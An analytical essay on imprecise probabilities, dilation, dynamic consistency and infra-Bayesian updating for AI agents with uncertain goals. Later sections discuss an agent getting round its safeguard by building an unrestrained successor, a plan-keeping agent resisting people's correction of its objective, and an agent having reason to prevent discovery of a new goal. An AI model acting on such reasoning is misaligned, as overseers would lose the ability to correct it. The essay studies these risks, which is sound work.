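Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if S is true and a sure payment of 0.4. Before the person answers, the bet is worth 0.5 under every distribution, so the agent takes it. After either answer, the bet's lower expectation is 0.1, so a maxmin agent that has conditioned each distribution on the answer takes the 0.4. If the agent can foresee this, it compares 0.5 without the answer to 0.4 with it, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to be told. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) uses an existing name for such a payment, "negative tuition".

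This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent maximising expected utility under a single distribution never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. After each result, the agent can still take the option that looked best beforehand, and it will switch only if another option now looks better. Its average payoff therefore cannot fall. With x = 0.8, for instance, the agent would take the bet after "agree", when it is worth 0.8, and the 0.4 after "disagree", for an average payoff of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

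No distribution in the set gives the answer a negative value. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the answer is worth nothing, since the agent would bet anyway, and its value rises to 0.15 as x approaches 0.1 or 0.9. The proof fails for the maxmin agent because it judges the bet by x = 0.1 after "agree" and by x = 0.9 after "disagree", and no single distribution is that pessimistic about the bet after both answers. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision and point out the conflict with Good's result.

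How much this matters depends on the decision rule. Under maximality, the agent rejects the sure 0.4 before the answer but may choose either option afterwards. A Hurwicz agent keeps the bet unless its pessimism α exceeds 0.625. An agent that minimizes maximum regret also keeps the bet, because the bet can do at most 0.3 worse than the sure payment, while the sure payment can do as much as 0.5 worse than the bet. So an agent can undergo dilation without changing its choice, but a very cautious rule makes a change likely.

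### White's objection

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation discredits imprecise probabilities. In his example, someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then toss it. You see the claim land face up. So the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and your probability for heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

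White finds this irrational for two reasons. First, seeing a sentence you know nothing about seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. Second, you could have predicted that your credence would spread, since seeing the negation would have produced the same interval. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your present credences should match those you expect to have later. In our example, the agent should then adopt the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 for S before it hears anything, and so ignore its evidence that the chance is 1/2.

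The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to each point. The person's answer is irrelevant to S only if X has a probability of exactly 0.5. If the agent knew that X was very likely, "agree" would be strong evidence for S, and if it knew that X was very unlikely, "agree" would be strong evidence against S. An agent that doesn't know which is true has to allow for both.

Each distribution satisfies Reflection, because its present probability for S is the average of its later ones. The distribution with x = 0.1 moves to 0.1 after "agree" and 0.9 after "disagree", while the one with x = 0.9 does the opposite. The interval is the same after either answer, but it is a poor summary of what the agent believes because it doesn't record which distribution is at which end.

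These replies seem right about belief. Five people with different estimates of X would also begin by agreeing about S and end by disagreeing, without any of them making a mistake. But the replies do not give the maxmin agent a reason to keep its bet.

### What kind of independence?

White's first complaint relies on a judgement that the answer has nothing to do with S. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, argue that this judgement is ambiguous, because several ideas that coincide for a single probability distribution come apart for a set:

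- **Stochastic independence.** Under every distribution in the set, the probability that two events both happen is the product of their separate probabilities.
- **Epistemic irrelevance.** Learning whether one event happened leaves the lowest and highest probabilities of the other unchanged.
- **Epistemic independence.** Each event is epistemically irrelevant to the other.

Stochastic independence implies epistemic independence, which means irrelevance in both directions. But epistemic independence does not imply stochastic independence, and irrelevance in one direction does not imply irrelevance in the other. Suppose four advisers all think a user is equally likely to say yes or no to a proposal. Two of them treat her answer as independent of whether the result will please her, and put the probability that it will at 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. The third puts it at 0.3 if she says yes and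 0.7 if she says no, and the fourth swaps these numbers. The advisers' probabilities that the result will please her range from 0.3 to 0.7 before she answers and after either answer, so her answer is epistemically irrelevant to whether it pleases her. The reverse irrelevance fails, because learning whether the result pleased her dilates the probability that she said yes from 0.5 to the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

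Stochastic independence rules out dilation. In our example, S and X are stochastically independent, so learning the truth about X alone would leave S at 0.5. But S is not stochastically independent of whether S and X agree, except at x = 0.5, and the agent learns whether they agree. Pedersen and Wheeler think White moves from one kind of independence to the other without noticing.

They go further and call dilation "improper" if the credal set leaves out something the agent knows about how the events are related. On their view, an agent that knows the answer is irrelevant to S should build this into its set, and that knowledge should override the widening. They also criticise the philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, for thinking that the agent must dilate under the theory. They claim that, in a consistent model, S and the answer can be dependent even though the answer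 is irrelevant to the agent's estimate of S.

An agent that is unsure about X can keep S at 0.5 after either answer only if it does something other than condition each distribution on the answer. To see why, take one distribution and let a be the probability that S and X are both true. If S stays at 0.5 after "agree", the case where both are false must also have probability a. If S stays at 0.5 after "disagree", the two remaining cases must have the same probability, b. S and X then each have probability a + b, and since the four cases sum to 1, that probability is exactly 0.5.

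Pedersen and Wheeler also offer a complete characterisation of dilation. Roughly, dilation occurs exactly when each possible result lowers the probability of S under every distribution whose updated probability is close to the lowest, and raises it under every distribution whose updated probability is close to the highest. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) give counterexamples to some of Pedersen and Wheeler's characterisations in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. One reason to apply this condition carefully is that it compares each distribution's updated probability with its own earlier one, whereas the definition of dilation compares it with the lowest and highest earlier probabilities in the whole set. The difference doesn't matter here because all the distributions start at 0.5.

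### Changing the update or the set

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways a defender of imprecise probabilities might avoid the problem of dilation. The defender could change the rule for updating the set of probabilities, or restrict which sets are reasonable so that dilation cannot arise.

A simple change to the update rule is to ignore evidence that only widens the range. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability has a similar effect, because it always selects the most precise estimate available. Our agent would then keep S at 0.5 and keep its bet. But the ignored answer might become useful later. Suppose the person has said "agree", and three people then report independently that the missing objective approves, each right 80% of the time. Each report multiplies the odds of X by 4, so the range for X rises from 0.1–0.9 to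 about 0.88–0.998. An agent that remembers the first answer knows that S and X agree, so it can apply the same range to S, while an agent that discarded the answer stays at 0.5.

This suggests the agent should store the answer even if it does not act on it yet. Another kind of rule keeps the original bet and still uses the evidence, but changes what the agent does with its earlier plans, which is the subject of the next section.

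Restricting the set would work if the agent could say whether X is more likely true than false. If its range for X were 0.7 to 0.9, "agree" would move S to between 0.7 and 0.9, and "disagree" would move it to between 0.1 and 0.3. The agent would lose precision but learn something useful from either answer. For a missing objective, though, the agent lacks this knowledge. A rule that forbids any range on both sides of 0.5 would make it pretend to know whether an objective it cannot express is likely to approve.

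### Losing opinions without probabilities

Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a loss similar to dilation arises for an agent that has no numerical credences and only makes judgements such as "I am at least as confident in this as in that". Replacing credal sets with comparative judgements therefore does not guarantee that an agent avoids this kind of loss.

In our example, the agent finds S and not-S equally likely whether X is true or false, but it cannot compare X with not-X. After it learns "agree", only two cases remain, S with X and not-S with not-X. If it still finds S and not-S equally likely, it must find these two cases equally likely. But it already found S with X as likely as not-S with X, and S with not-X as likely as not-S with not-X. All four cases would then be equally likely, which would make X as likely as not-X. The agent had no opinion about that, so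 it has to give up its opinion that S and not-S are equally likely.

Eva and Stern survey the principles one could abandon to avoid this result but do not recommend abandoning any of them. Their argument weakens White's objection as a case against credal sets in particular, though it does not show that losing an opinion is harmless. Any theory that lets an agent suspend judgement about X faces a similar problem unless it rejects one of these principles. A Bayesian who gives X a probability of 0.5 avoids the problem, but only by treating ignorance about X as equal confidence in X and its negation.

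Another objection concerns accuracy. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, judge a belief state by whether the guesses it permits are true. Suppose an agent must guess either S, to which it gives a probability of 0.5, or another claim, to which it gives 0.4. It should guess S. If its probability for S instead ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, it could guess either. By its original probabilities, this would make a wrong guess more likely, so moving from the precise state to the imprecise one is a mistake.

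However, Builes and colleagues use "dilate" to mean widening the range without any new evidence. Our agent widens its range because it has received an answer, so their argument does not count against it. Their argument does count against the advice White draws from Reflection, which is to adopt the wide range in advance, because the agent would then abandon 0.5 before learning anything.

They also find no accuracy-based reason against the opposite move, from an imprecise state to any single distribution in it. After the answer, the agent could therefore settle on 0.5 again and take the bet, or equally settle on 0.2 and take the sure payment, so accuracy alone does not restore its original choice.

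### Does dilation push opinions apart?

Bayesians often answer the charge that their priors are arbitrary by citing a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the opinions of agents who start with different priors and see the same evidence will almost surely merge in the long run. Seidenfeld and others have described dilation as the opposite, because shared evidence moves the members of a credal set further apart.

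Stewart and Nielsen show that this is misleading. Blackwell and Dubins measure disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event. In an example with the same numbers as ours, two distributions give an uncertain event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Their overall disagreement is 0.8 before the evidence and still 0.8 after either result. In our example, the agent was already unsure about X, and the answer tied S to X, so the agent is now just as unsure about S.

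Stewart and Nielsen use the term "distention" for cases where the largest disagreement grows whichever result occurs. They give another example in which no event dilates, but two distributions that start 0.1 apart end up about 0.17 or 0.11 apart, depending on the result. Neither dilation nor distention therefore implies the other.

This makes dilation less alarming as a description of the agent's beliefs, but it helps little when the agent has to choose. Before the answer, the agent's bet depended only on S, which it understood well, but afterwards the bet's value depends on its uncertainty about X.

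### When would human feedback do this?

An agent is more likely to receive feedback without knowing how it relates to the goal than to be told only whether two hidden facts agree. Pedersen and Wheeler describe two tosses of a fair coin, where the second may depend on the first in an unknown way. It might always match the first or always differ from it. Learning how the second toss landed therefore widens the probability that the first landed heads from 0.5 to the interval from 0 to 1. An agent is in the same position if it knows that a user says yes to half its proposals but doesn't know whether "yes" goes with the first goal or the second.

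Usually the agent will know something in between. Suppose it asks the user whether the instruction meant the first goal. With probability 1 − ε, she answers that question and is right 80% of the time. With probability ε, the missing objective determines her reply, which may be related to S in any way. The probability of S then ranges from 0.8(1 − ε) to 0.8 + 0.2ε after a "yes", and from 0.2(1 − ε) to 0.2 + 0.8ε after a "no".

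The agent chooses between the bet on S and a sure payment of 0.45. If it doesn't ask, the bet guarantees it an expected payoff of 0.5. The last column gives the lowest expected payoff if it asks, hears the reply and then chooses by maxmin.

| ε | S after "yes" | S after "no" | Guarantee if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.585 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 to 0.86 | 0.14 to 0.44 | 0.505 |
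| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.450 |

Dilation begins once ε exceeds 3/8. Below that, "yes" makes S more likely under every distribution and "no" makes it less likely, even though the agent's estimate becomes less precise. A maxmin agent already prefers not to ask once ε exceeds 5/16, so it can refuse free evidence even where there is no dilation.

Both thresholds are high. Dilation would not occur in this example for an agent that mostly understands what its users' answers mean, even if the agent had some doubt about its list of goals. The threshold falls if the users are less reliable. If they answered the question correctly only 60% of the time, dilation would begin at an ε of 1/6.

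More feedback of the same kind may not narrow the range. At ε = 0.5, if the unknown connection is the same every time and the replies are otherwise independent, a second "yes" widens the range for S from 0.40–0.90 to about 0.31–0.99. *Divisive conditioning* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1997) shows that in some statistical models dilation also occurs in the limit as data accumulate.

The agent needs evidence about the feedback itself. It could ask about old instructions whose meaning somebody has since confirmed, and count how often "yes" was right. This would help if the user's replies about old instructions depend on the missing objective the same way her replies about new ones do. The three reports about X in the first example had the same effect. They narrowed the range for S because the agent started with some limits on X.

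If the range for X starts as 0 to 1, no number of favourable reports will narrow it, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1. The encyclopedia calls this problem belief inertia. If an agent begins with a vacuous set for what the missing objective approves of, and then learns that S and X agree, fallible reports about X cannot restore its estimate of S. It would need to learn about S independently of X, for example by asking the user which of the two goals she meant.

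## Will the agent keep to its own plan?

In the dilation example, a maxmin agent planned to bet on S but, whichever answer it heard, switched to a sure payment it had ranked lower. An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers its original plan after learning something. A maxmin agent that conditions every distribution in its set on the evidence can be dynamically inconsistent in much simpler cases, including a two-step version of Ellsberg's urn.

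As before, 30 of the urn's 90 balls are red, but the other 60 are now black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and says whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is correct. Planning to bet on black is equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 2/3. Planning to bet on red is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 1/3. Before the draw, a maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

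Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. Let t be the probability of black before the draw, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Conditioning gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + t), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and black a probability of t/(1/3 + t), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red. Its behaviour as a whole guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning, compared with 2/3 under the plan it dropped.

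An agent with a single value of t never changes its plan in this way. If t is above 1/3, it plans to bet on black and still wants to after hearing "not yellow". The maxmin agent changes its mind because its worst case is now an urn with no black balls. Drawing a yellow ball from that urn was likely and would have won the agent its prize, but conditioning on "not yellow" removes that possible win from the calculation.

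### Elga's pair of bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that sequences of choices show that rational agents need precise probabilities. In his example, an agent is offered two bets on the same coin, one after the other. One bet is on tails and the other is on heads, and each wins 15 if correct and loses 10 if not. Anyone who takes both gains 5 however the coin lands.

Suppose the probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Each bet then has a lower expectation of −5, so a maxmin agent that judges the offers separately refuses both and misses a guaranteed gain. Elga argued that a rational agent who knows in advance that both offers are coming will take at least one, and that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities requires it to do so.

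Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the agent should take its later choice into account. If it has accepted the tails bet, it will also accept the heads bet, because adding it turns a worst case of −5 into a certain 5. If it has refused the tails bet, it will also refuse the heads bet and end with 0. It therefore accepts both. Chandler proves that a maxmin agent with this foresight takes at least one of the bets for any range of probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent is sure it will choose rationally later, remember its first choice and not change its beliefs about the coin.

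Under the more permissive rules, an agent that looks ahead can still refuse both bets. E-admissibility allows either response to the second offer, so the agent cannot use the rule to predict its own choice. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to accept or refuse the heads bet whatever it does first. Then at a 0.8 probability of heads, refusing the tails bet is worth 5 and accepting it is worth 0, so refusal is permissible. The agent may then judge the heads bet by the distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.2, and refuse that bet too. Maximality and interval dominance allow the same sequence.

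Elga acknowledged the point about maxmin in an erratum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia also reports Bradley and Steele's view that a decision rule may legitimately permit an agent to refuse both bets, and adds that Elga's argument, if valid, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. This seems a fair defence of using sets of probabilities to model belief, but an agent that gives up a certain 5 still does worse according to every distribution in its set.

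### Three ways to stay consistent

Elga's problem is easy to solve because accepting the tails bet changes what the agent will want later. In the urn problem, the agent can foresee that it will bet on red, but it can't prevent this unless someone lets it commit beforehand. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 for a binding bet on black, or to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow.

A resolute agent chooses a whole plan by its original standard and then carries it out. In the urn it bets on black and keeps its guarantee of 2/3. With Elga's coin it compares four plans by their lower expectations, which are 5 for taking both bets, 0 for taking neither and −5 for taking either one alone, so it takes both. Being resolute also helps an agent that uses maximality, because taking both bets is better than taking neither under every distribution.

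The drawback is that a resolute agent must at some point act against its updated beliefs and its decision rule. Chandler also points out that Elga's agent gets one offer and then another, never a choice between whole plans, and he thinks an agent can be rational without the power to bind herself. This is a serious limitation for a person, but designers may be able to build an artificial agent that carries out its plans, and they would then have to decide whether they want one that does.

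*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) instead requires the set of distributions to be rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution made by taking one member's probabilities for which message the agent will receive and, for each message, any member's probabilities for what follows it. A maxmin agent can then find the worst case one step at a time, and it keeps to its plan if it conditions on the evidence.

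The urn's set is not rectangular. One member gives "not yellow" a probability of 1, and another gives black a probability of 0 after "not yellow". A rectangular set must also contain their combination, in which every ball is red. It must also contain a distribution that gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3 and red a probability of 1/3 after that, which makes red's overall probability 1/9. The enlarged set therefore lets red's probability range from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The lower expectation of "black or yellow" is now 0, and that of "red or yellow" is 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and does so, but it is consistent only because it adopted the worse plan from the start.

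The enlargement also depends on what the agent expects to hear. If the message were "red" or "not red", the original set would already be rectangular and would need no enlargement. One can treat the enlarged set as a tool for choosing rather than a record of belief, but an agent that uses it still gives up the guarantee. In the dilation example, rectangularity would make the probability of S range from 0.1 to 0.9 even before the person spoke, so the agent would take the sure 0.4 immediately.

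### Is this a sunk-cost fallacy?

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that these difficulties discredit the preferences that lead to them. If Ellsberg's choices are rational, they say, then so is behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They prefer to explain the choices as a mistake people make when they bet on an urn using habits suited to dealing with other people.

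In the urn example, suppose one agent would have won 1 on yellow and another would have won nothing. Both learn that the ball is not yellow, so they now face the same bets. If both are resolute maxmin agents, the first bets on black and the second on red, although they differ only in a prize that neither can still win. The second bets on red because its original comparison was between a bet on red, worth 1/3, and a bet on black, worth at least 0.

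Marciano Siniscalchi's reply in the same year, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, treats avoiding information as a trade-off. Information and commitment are both valuable to an agent that is averse to uncertainty, but hearing a message can undo a commitment. In the urn example, an agent that can commit to a plan loses nothing by hearing whether the ball is yellow, since one available plan is to bet on black regardless. The agent benefits from staying ignorant only when it cannot rely on its later self to follow the plan.

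This answers the complaint about information better than the one about sunk costs, because commitment is what makes the agent's choice depend on the lost prize. But the dependence has a reason. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so an agent that wins on yellow already does well there and needs protection against urns with many black balls. It gets that protection if it must apply one plan to many draws. Over 900 draws with replacement from the same urn, "black or yellow" wins about 600 times whatever the urn contains, while "red or yellow" may win about 300 times or nearly every time. If there is only one draw and the ball has already turned out not to be yellow, the agent can no longer win on yellow, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint is harder to dismiss.

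### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism builds the resolute agent's plan into how the agent updates its beliefs. A belief state is an infradistribution, which is a set of pairs. Aryal and colleagues write each pair as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ scales it and b is an added constant. If f gives the agent's total reward in each history, the pair assigns f the value λ·E_μ(f) + b, and the agent uses the lowest of these values across the set.

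Let L equal 1 in histories that fit the observation and 0 in the others. Let g be the total reward the agent gets in each history under its plan. The update has three steps:

1. Restrict each measure to the histories that fit the observation, without scaling it back up to a total of 1.
2. Add to its constant the expected reward from the histories that the observation excluded. Together, these steps turn (λμ, b) into (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).
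3. Shift and rescale all the values in the same way, so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1.

Ordinary conditioning scales up each distribution separately, which erases how well each one predicted the observation. It also discards the value of the histories that the observation rules out. adamShimi's introduction to infra-Bayesianism lists the ability to update without throwing away useful information as one of the theory's attractions.

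The update is linear, so the agent only needs to follow the extreme members of the set. In the urn these are the compositions with no black balls and with no yellow ones. After the agent hears "not yellow", they look like this:

| | No black balls | No yellow balls |
|---|---|---|
| Weight left on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight left on black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Constant from winning on yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Value of betting on black | 2/3 | 2/3 |
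| Value of betting on red | 1 | 1/3 |

Black is worth 2/3 in the worst case and red 1/3, as before the draw, so the agent bets on black. The third step changes nothing here because the worst-case values of a sure 0 and a sure 1 are already 0 and 1.

In the dilation example, X is the claim that the missing objective approves, and its probability x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent plans to bet on S whichever answer it hears. After "agree", the weight left on S is x/2, and the constant from the bet it would have held after "disagree" is (1 − x)/2, so keeping the bet is worth 0.5 for every x. Taking the sure 0.4 instead is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + (1 − x)/2, which is at worst 0.25, when x is 0.9. The agent therefore keeps the bet and has no reason to pay to avoid the answer.

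Rescaling turns these values into 0.9 and 0.4. The 0.4 is what one would expect for a sure payment. The 0.9 reflects how much the bet adds to the plan's guarantee across both possible answers. It is not the agent's probability for S, which may still be as low as 0.1.

For an agent with a single distribution, the constant is the same for every option, and the third step removes it. This leaves the ordinary conditional expectation, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993 in terms of preferences between acts.

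### The price of the constant

The constant records what the agent would have gained in histories that did not happen, so the agent cannot update on the evidence alone. After "not yellow", its choice depends on the prize for a yellow ball, which it can no longer win. Let this prize be y instead of 1. In the worst case, a bet on black is then worth 2y/3 and a bet on red is worth 1/3, so the agent bets on black if y is above 1/2 and on red if it is below. If the agent can randomise, it does best to bet on black with probability y, which guarantees (1 + y)/3.

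The constant also depends on how the agent would have acted. Suppose the agent in the dilation example would have taken the sure 0.4 after "disagree". The constant after "agree" is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for every x. Betting on S is worth x/2 + 0.2, or 0.25 in the worst case, while taking the 0.4 again is worth 0.4. The agent therefore takes the sure payment after both answers, even though betting after both would guarantee 0.5. The update makes each choice fit the rest of the plan, but to find the best plan, the agent has to start by comparing plans that cover every branch, and the number of branches grows very quickly with the length of the task.

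A defender of the update can appeal to learning guarantees. A regret bound compares policies by their results under the agent's original hypotheses, so designers who want an algorithm to meet one have good reason to choose an update that keeps the original evaluation. But this does not explain why an agent that has seen the evidence should care about its earlier view, unless somebody gains from its keeping to that view.

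### Updating an uncertain goal

An agent unsure of its objective has a further difficulty with the constant, because it needs a utility function to value the excluded histories. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* solves this by giving each utility function in the set its own constant. After a history h, the update multiplies each function's values for what can still happen by the probability of reaching h, then adds the expected value, measured by that function, that the agent's behaviour achieves in the excluded histories.

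The inferred goal values A, B and C at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the other goal values them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to a house or an office, where it will take one of the three actions. The best plan without further randomising is to take the moderate action B in one place, say the house, and to ask (C) in the other. Its expected value is 0.6 under both goals. If the coin sends the agent to the house and it applies maxmin afresh to its two goals, it will choose C instead of the planned B, because C guarantees 0.5 and B guarantees only 0.4.

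The updated infrafunction includes what the agent would have done at the office, where asking contributes 0.25 under the inferred goal and 0.4 under the other goal.

| Action in the house | Inferred goal | Other goal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

So the agent keeps to B. More generally, Diffractor says that goals the agent serves well in other branches tend to stop determining the worst case, so the agent can attend to the rest. The set can also be a ball around the visible utility, as in the ball theorem, so the agent doesn't need a list of goals to update.

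Whether this is desirable depends on who would have benefited at the office. If the agent actually serves many households and offices, asking in some of them partly serves the other goal. If a single coin toss settles the matter, the people in the house get an action worth only 0.4 under the other goal because of a visit to the office that never happened.

Diffractor's consistency theorem holds for any environment, any history h and any behaviour outside h. If the agent uses the updated infrafunction to choose what to do after h, its overall policy scores at least as well by the original infrafunction as it would if the agent used any other infrafunction to choose. This is because the updated value of a course of action after h equals the original value of the whole policy that contains it, so the same choice maximises both. An agent that randomises to guard against errors in its utility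 function therefore never expects to gain by rewriting itself to maximise a single function instead.

### Keeping a goal and building a successor

Diffractor takes this as a form of reflective stability, meaning that a more capable agent would not want to remove its own safeguard. The commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* who worried about a second optimiser without the agent's safeguards also objects to this view. The commenter thinks the important kind of stability is that the agent almost never gets around its safeguard by such indirect means, and that keeping the same infrafunction is neither necessary for this nor strongly related to it. Hard tasks tend to involve creating new optimisation procedures, and by default these will not inherit the agent's restraint.

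The objection is right that the theorem leaves a gap. Building a successor is an action like any other, so it can be part of the policy that the updated infrafunction ranks highest. The theorem shows that the agent cannot gain by changing the standard by which it chooses, but it does not limit which machines the agent might build under a policy that is good by that standard.

Another commenter tries to show that a quantilizer's random sampling would be stable in the stronger sense, but ends up doubting it. Suppose the reference distribution is human behaviour, and building a quantilizer and building a plain optimiser are equally likely under it. The commenter sees no reason why the agent would favour the quantilizer. If anything, the plain optimiser may look better by the visible utility, the measure that the agent distrusts.

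The original objector does think infrafunctions could help. An agent that scores histories can work out that a particular successor would have bad consequences, provided the agent's infrafunction either treats a successor's actions much like its own or becomes very pessimistic about unfamiliar states of the world. The agent would then have the same reason to give a successor the safeguard as to keep its own. This is plausible, but the protection would come from the utility functions in the set, because the update only preserves whatever caution they already contain.

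### When the missing objective turns up

The updates so far assume that the agent's set of possibilities stays fixed while it learns which are true. But someone may later give the robot arm a way to represent the distance between the cups and the table. The objective it previously could not express would then become a candidate like any other.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a person's awareness can grow. Someone choosing a film may have considered only French and German thrillers and comedies. She refines her possibilities, by splitting each of them, if she realises that the language may be easy or hard, and expands them, by adding to them, if she realises that the film may be a drama. Under a popular rule for both cases, which Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, the ratio of her credences in two incompatible claims she had already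 considered should stay the same.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is not a general requirement. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they are planning your surprise party. This new possibility makes it more likely that they are just good friends, relative to their having an affair, even though you had already considered both.

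The robot arm could face a similar case. Suppose it starts with equal credence that a push is a deliberate correction or an accident. The push it feels has probability 0.1 if accidental but only 0.01 if deliberate, because no goal on its list explains it. The push is then ten times as likely to be an accident as a correction. Now the robot learns to represent distance from the table. It gives this goal half the weight among the possible goals behind a correction, and under it the push has probability 0.5. The average probability of the push under a correction rises from 0.01 to 0.255, so a correction is now about two and a half times as likely as an accident. A robot that kept the old ratio would still treat the push as a probable accident, even though the new goal explains it.

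One could save the rule by splitting the change into two steps, so that awareness first grows with the ratio preserved and credences then change separately. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as ad hoc because nothing new would prompt the second step. They also consider a weaker rule, which keeps fixed only the credences conditional on the old possibilities being exhaustive. This rule fails for refinements because the old possibilities remain exhaustive, so it again prevents any change. They conclude that there is no clear way to separate the credences a discovery affects from those it doesn't affect, and so no general way to revise as little as possible.

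They do allow that reverse Bayesianism may hold in restricted settings, such as a list of mutually exclusive theories, and rival goals may be such a setting. If two goals still predict the person's behaviour as they did before, adding another need not change the ratio of the robot's credences in them. But the robot must still decide how much credence to give the new goal, which that ratio doesn't determine.

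If the agent's catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", already contained the new goal, discovering that goal would only split the hypothesis, and discovery would be an ordinary case of learning. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all in this way, since it would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities from which its own are subtracted. An infrafunction can avoid part of this problem, because a distance bound may include the new goal even if nobody has written it down. The agent could even have planned for the discovery by choosing a policy for responding to whatever explanation people later gave. But it may have trouble finding such a policy in advance, when it cannot yet express what the explanation would mean.

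If the new goal lies outside the original set, dynamic consistency makes it harder for people to correct the agent. In the theorem, every later standard is ranked by the original one. Suppose the original set contains only the inferred goal, and people show the agent that the other goal is the right one. By the agent's original standard, switching from A to C lowers the value of its actions from 0.9 to 0.5, so an agent that keeps perfectly to its plan continues with A.

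### Plans that allow for discovery

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* examines this problem for agents that choose a policy from a starting point and keep to it as evidence arrives. A closed-minded agent of this kind ignores new possibilities. It is dynamically consistent, but its plan may stop making sense, for instance if it learns of a rule that makes a planned action impossible. An open-minded agent asks which prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. Among the plans that fit what it has already done, it then follows the one that would have been best under that prior.

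Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If she is committed to driving straight, a normal driver foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. If she would swerve when the other driver goes straight, he goes straight and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. Alice therefore plans never to swerve. Then the other driver goes straight, and she considers for the first time that he may be a "crazy" type who goes straight whatever she plans. With credence q in that type, never swerving is worth −10q and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if q is above 1/10.

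But a normal driver can predict this too. He goes straight to make her think of the crazy type, and she swerves, losing 1 compared with a closed-minded Alice. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows that, in general, no agent can both follow the best plan by its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. An agent could be open-minded only when this can't be exploited, but in this game it would keep driving straight at a driver who may really be crazy. The Center prefers the exploitable version, which seems right when ignoring a possibility could be disastrous.

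It leaves open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as their beliefs. The game suggests one danger in this, since anyone who can bring a new objective to the agent's attention can influence what it does. An agent that averages over the two goals above switches from A to C once its credence in the other goal exceeds 4/11. To stop the agent, a user would only have to raise its credence in an invented goal above that threshold.

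The Center also lists conditions under which an open-minded agent might want to close its mind. One is that the agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it does not currently endorse, and a change of objective easily meets this condition. An agent certain of the inferred goal expects to lose 0.4 by that goal's standards if it later adopts the other goal, so it has a reason to prevent the discovery. An agent with a credence of 0.1 in the other goal has a reason to allow the discovery. If it expects to learn the truth before acting, it will take A under the inferred goal and C under the other, so staying open is worth 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07 more than committing to A. To have the same reason to stay open to a goal it cannot yet express, the agent would need some grounds to expect that its later self will serve that goal better than its present plan does.
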